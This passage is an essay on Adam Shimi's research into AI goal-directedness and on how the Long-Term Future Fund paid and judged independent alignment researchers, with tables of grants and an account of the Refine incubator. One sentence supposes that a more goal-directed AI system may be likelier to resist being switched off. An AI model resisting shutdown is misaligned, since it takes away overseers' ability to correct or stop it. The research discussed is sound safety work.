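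His third comparison was with proofs that certain techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of almost any ability could have almost any goal, similarly rules out arguments that an intelligent system will behave well simply because it understands what people want. It does not prove that AI will be dangerous.

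Shimi called such analyses the most important use of his time. Four more essays in the series examine other researchers' methods. This work was closer to the distillation Gleave had valued than to the formal theory in Shimi's plan, because he explained existing arguments and showed where critics should test them.

### Later work on goal-directedness

Other researchers continued to work on Shimi's questions. Morgan Rogers published five posts on goal-directedness between January and August 2022, according to LessWrong's index, and from 2024 several groups posted attempts to measure it in simple simulated agents and in language models. One approach tests whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few states. Like focus, it compares a system with policies suited to a goal. Its developers have tested it in small simulated environments, and they noted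 that the most rigorous existing definitions are hard to calculate in realistic settings, as Shimi had said of his own. These similarities do not show that they built on his work.

In August 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard raised a more fundamental challenge in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They found technical and conceptual problems both with identifying goals from behaviour and with finding them in a model's internal states, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, Shimi could not have found a single correct formula by working longer, and moving from behaviour to internal structure would not have solved the problem.

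Their conclusion would still allow a more modest result. Dennett's stance already requires the observer to decide which goals to consider and how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Researchers who agree on those choices could still compare how goal-directed two systems are and check whether the more goal-directed one is more likely to resist being switched off.

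## What the case shows about funding independent researchers

Shimi was one of several independent researchers the LTFF funded in 2021. John Wentworth, who had criticised Shimi's definitions, received $35,000 in the spring to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that AI systems will learn many of the same concepts as people because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. Joe Collman, one of Shimi's co-authors on the literature review, received $35,000 by July for work on amplification, a family of proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Tegan McCaslin received $80,401 for research on AI forecasting and strategy. Collman and McCaslin had each received two earlier grants from the fund.

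### Pay and track records

The fund did not publish the length of those three grants, so their monthly rates cannot be calculated. The table shows some 2021 grants to individuals for which the fund did publish a length.

| Grantee | Amount | Months | Per month | What the fund knew about the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedikt Hoeltgen | $19,020 | 10 | $1,902 | Papers in philosophy, a place with an Oxford research group |
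| James Bernardi | $28,320 | 8 | $3,540 | Experience as a machine learning engineer |
| Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 | 9 | $5,000 | Little, except that Wentworth would be teaching him |
| Adam Shimi, first grant | $60,000 | 12 | $5,000 | A doctorate and several months of posts |
| John Wentworth, second grant | $50,000 | 6 | $8,333 | A large body of alignment research |
| Anonymous | $90,000 | 6 | $15,000 | A strong record in alignment |

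Shimi's rate was typical for a newcomer. If the top-up covered the same year, his rate was about $6,450 a month, still well below Wentworth's.

By April 2023, the fund often used a rule of thumb, especially for unproven grantees, of offering about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry in the same place (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*). Under that rule, Shimi's $60,000 grant corresponds to an industry salary of about $86,000. Habryka added that self-employed people should receive 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On his figures, the grant was worth about as much as an employee's salary of $43,000–50,000.

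The same report lists a grant very similar to Shimi's. In September 2022 Brian Porter received $60,000 for a year to move from academic philosophy into alignment research. That month the fund also granted Wentworth $180,000 for a year. Wentworth's rate had been about 1.7 times Shimi's in 2021, and in 2022 it was three times Porter's. The fund was paying more for a proven researcher but apparently still paying the same for a newcomer's trial year.

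### Tenure and concrete output

Hubinger wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's spring report that he found Wentworth's project exciting, but would have supported him even if he hadn't. He thought people who have shown that they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others find unpromising. Without such tenure, researchers have a reason to propose whatever their funder already believes in.

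Habryka later made a related argument about Alexander Turner, to whom the fund awarded a one-year grant of $220,000 in 2023. Habryka had long doubted Turner's research directions, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that showed he had been partly wrong.

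This kind of trust can also help a researcher's collaborators get funded. Hubinger had mixed feelings about a project by David Reber, a newcomer, but supported it partly because Reber would be working with Michael Cohen, who had a strong record. Reber's grant was $3,273. By July Reber had stopped working with Cohen, and the fund paid Bernardi $28,320, almost nine times as much, to take over the project. Hubinger wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that his view of the project was mostly the same, and that he preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators.

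This kind of freedom also caused a legal problem. Wentworth's second grant was for general research, and the LTFF passed it to a private funder because a charity might not be allowed to pay for some of the work. Bergal and colleagues said they intended to make similar grants through EA Funds in future.

Shimi had no claim to tenure when he first applied, since his record in alignment was too short for Gleave to be confident about him. He still had considerable freedom. He had planned to formalise goal-directedness, but by October 2021 he was writing about how alignment researchers gain knowledge, and two months later the fund reported that it was still excited about his research. But unlike a tenured professor, he had no income beyond the end of the grant. Even Wentworth had to go back for more money twice in about a year and a half.

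Gleave put more weight on results when he assessed Collman. He credited Collman with finding a new problem in AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the truth. Collman had also suggested dividing a debater into separate agents, one of which would argue behind a veil of ignorance. Gleave thought this promising but couldn't assess it fully because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. He hesitated because the earlier grants had produced little tangible output, but gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research may produce nothing at first. He said he would give concrete output more weight in any future renewal.

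Gleave's position is compatible with Hubinger's as long as a researcher keeps publishing. They conflict when someone with a good record stops, because outsiders may not be able to tell a risky project that is slowly succeeding from one that is failing. Shimi published regularly, so the fund had plenty to read, but he apparently never finished the formal definition. Whether he would have passed Gleave's test depends on whether his many posts count as concrete output. The fund published no further renewal that would settle this. He is not on its list of grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and by then he had a job.

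### How earlier grants turned out

The best outside evidence on such grants is Sempere's (2021) review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

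| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40% and found it disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His table supports a somewhat higher figure, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 received 41% of the money. Six other grants had very little information, so the true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all of them failed, to 74%, if all of them succeeded. Sempere followed up on some of the grants that had left little trace online and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

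The verdicts are also one person's quick judgements. Sempere published only two of them, partly to spare grantees whose projects had failed, so readers cannot check the rest. He noted commenters' warning that the fund in 2018 was quite different from the one in 2021. The sample also included grants for work other than research, such as the two he published, which went to a maker of videos about AI and a community centre in Moscow.

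Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare much better. He drew from this a model in which people first pursue something for free, show they can do it, and are then paid for it. Shimi fits the model, because the literature review that impressed Gleave came before the grant. Sempere noted that the model has tradeoffs but did not list them. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford months of unpaid work.

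### The dangers of working alone

Daniel Eth supported McCaslin's third grant mainly because of her work on the first two. She had written a report comparing the brains of birds and primates, and had drafted another on whether evolution and deep learning find the same mental abilities hard to produce. Eth thought academics were unlikely to do this work, because it crossed several disciplines and required judgements, based on very little data, that many of them would consider unscientific. This is one of the better arguments for paying people outside universities. Gleave had made a similar point about Shimi's distillation, which academia also does little to reward.

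Eth was nevertheless unsure that working independently was best for McCaslin, and he described three dangers for anyone who does so for long. He thought the most serious was that their research could drift away from what the field needs and end up almost worthless. Independent researchers also tend to get too little feedback on their projects and skills, and their good work may go unnoticed because they belong to no organisation or network that would share it. He suggested addressing the last two problems by sharing unfinished work more widely.

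Shimi already did this, and it brought him detailed criticism of his posts from researchers such as Shah, Ngo and Wentworth, but he still drifted. In January 2021 he rejected Kokotajlo's advice to start from the arguments about AI risk, and he came round to a similar view only in August. The advice was right, but nobody had the authority to insist that he take it. A supervisor might have saved him those months, though one with mistaken views could have delayed him longer.

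His posts also reached the right readers, at least while he was writing them. It is harder to tell whether anyone used his ideas later.

Shimi came to think that posting was a poor way for most beginners to get feedback. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he wrote that the Alignment Forum gives little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. Most feedback comes from asking other researchers directly, and newcomers usually don't know any. Shimi had been luckier, having worked with Hubinger since mid-2020.

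Other managers shared Eth's preference for organisations. When Thomas Larsen evaluated a $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom in early 2023, he wrote that working at an organisation is generally more productive than independent research and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs. He supported the grant because Bloom would probably not get one of those jobs, given how competitive they were. Gleave had likewise treated Shimi's grant as support during a job search.

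### Conjecture and Refine

Shimi's search ended at Conjecture, an alignment company in London founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Its announcement in April 2022, a year after the payout date of Shimi's first grant, named him as one of the formerly independent researchers among its founders and early staff. The founders chose to run a business with outside investors partly to give researchers several years of security to develop ideas, which the LTFF's short grants did not provide. They put Shimi in charge of a structure that would host independent researchers funded from elsewhere, and of an incubator for new ones.

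The LTFF funded the incubator, Refine, which ran from August to October 2022. Shimi wanted more people to approach alignment in new ways. He thought existing programmes, which placed beginners under established researchers, taught them to see the problem as their mentors did. He also thought many capable people stayed away because they wrongly believed they needed to know all the earlier literature, or advanced mathematics and philosophy.

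The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They received a stipend, travel and housing, first in France and then at Conjecture's offices in London.

The programme began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers gain knowledge. For the remaining ten weeks, each participant repeated the same cycle:

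1. The participant developed an idea.
2. Shimi discussed its assumptions, strengths and limits with them.
3. If the idea still led somewhere, the participant pursued the questions that the discussion had raised.
4. If it did not, the participant wrote up what they had learned and started on another.

Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, commenting on every approach without steering participants towards his own. They received criticism much more regularly than he had as a grantee. He worried that constant judgement would demoralise them, so he planned to evaluate people only when selecting them and after the programme ended. Hubinger, Wentworth, Kosoy and two other researchers agreed to assess the work of at least some participants.

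In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published by Conjecture in November 2022, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five. He had wanted it to produce researchers with their own radically different agendas, and none of the five participants had one. Two were pursuing their own ideas along fairly established lines, and one was still developing a direction. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

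Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the goal hard enough. He had advertised mostly on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, where he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. Most participants did well on the traits he now considered essential, such as generating ideas and coping with the emotional and material strain of independent research, but each needed to improve on at least one. He thought he should have spent more time early on showing participants the state of the field and having them look for flaws in existing accounts of the problem.

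The score is a harsh measure of a three-month programme, and Shimi also reported several good results. Participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told him that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some of them had already been working in alignment and there was no comparison group. The retrospective also omits the outside assessors' individual verdicts.

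The LTFF later funded at least two of the five as independent researchers. It granted Bricman $50,182 in November 2022 for a year's research and computing costs, and Leake $30,000 in February 2023 for six months. Leake's grant came to $5,000 a month, the same rate as Shimi's.

Shimi planned no second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of training new researchers, because it leaves them with the hard question of what must be done to solve alignment. He preferred to work on that question with his own team at Conjecture. He thought others were better at training, particularly SERI MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with established mentors. The LTFF had given it $316,000 in June 2022. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up that grant, thought the programme had greatly increased the number of mentored places. But he noted that it offered fewer natural routes into a supervised job than an internship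 would, and many of its participants later applied to the LTFF for funding for independent projects.

### The fund's later course

The LTFF grew quickly after Shimi's grants. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money became scarcer. Bergal and colleagues raised the fund's standard at the end of 2022 and calculated that 28% of the grants made earlier that year would have failed the new one. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that met the higher standard. An independent researcher's renewal could therefore depend on how much donors had given that month as well as on the quality of the work.

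In a later appeal for donations, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the fund estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of work. That is about $100,000 per person-year, two-thirds more than Shimi's first grant.

The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they explained that many other funders now supported AI safety and that they had other valuable things to do with their time. Grants to individuals were also among those that had caused legal difficulties for CEA and taken up disproportionate time, though in 2020 Habryka had presented CEA's ability to make such grants as one of the fund's main advantages.

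About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and other projects within the fund's scope. Most of this would go through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Habryka where several funders choose grants together. Its first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million, and individuals could apply. The other roughly $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund as a starting grant.

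The new fund also accepts applications from individuals. Its grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, so a request like Shimi's would be an ordinary size. But its priorities are different. At the launch, EA Funds argued that the field already has many ways to find and train people but lacks organisations able to employ them. On this view, a grant like Shimi's is most useful if it leads to a job or a new organisation.

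The new fund also has full-time staff, who should be able to answer applicants faster than the LTFF's part-time managers could. But the outgoing managers thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop a deep understanding of a research area, and had relied instead on people who spent most of their time on work like that of their grantees. Shimi's first application illustrates their concern, because it depended on Gleave's own reading of Shimi's posts.

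Smaller grants are available elsewhere. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* page lists 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, chosen by 22 people the platform has given budgets. The average grant is about $15,000, enough for three months at Shimi's original rate.

Donors cannot yet compare the new fund's judgement with the old one's. Giving What We Can, which advises donors where to give, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and relied on it for its recommendations, but has not yet evaluated the successor. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with representative explanations of its grants, the first before the end of 2026.
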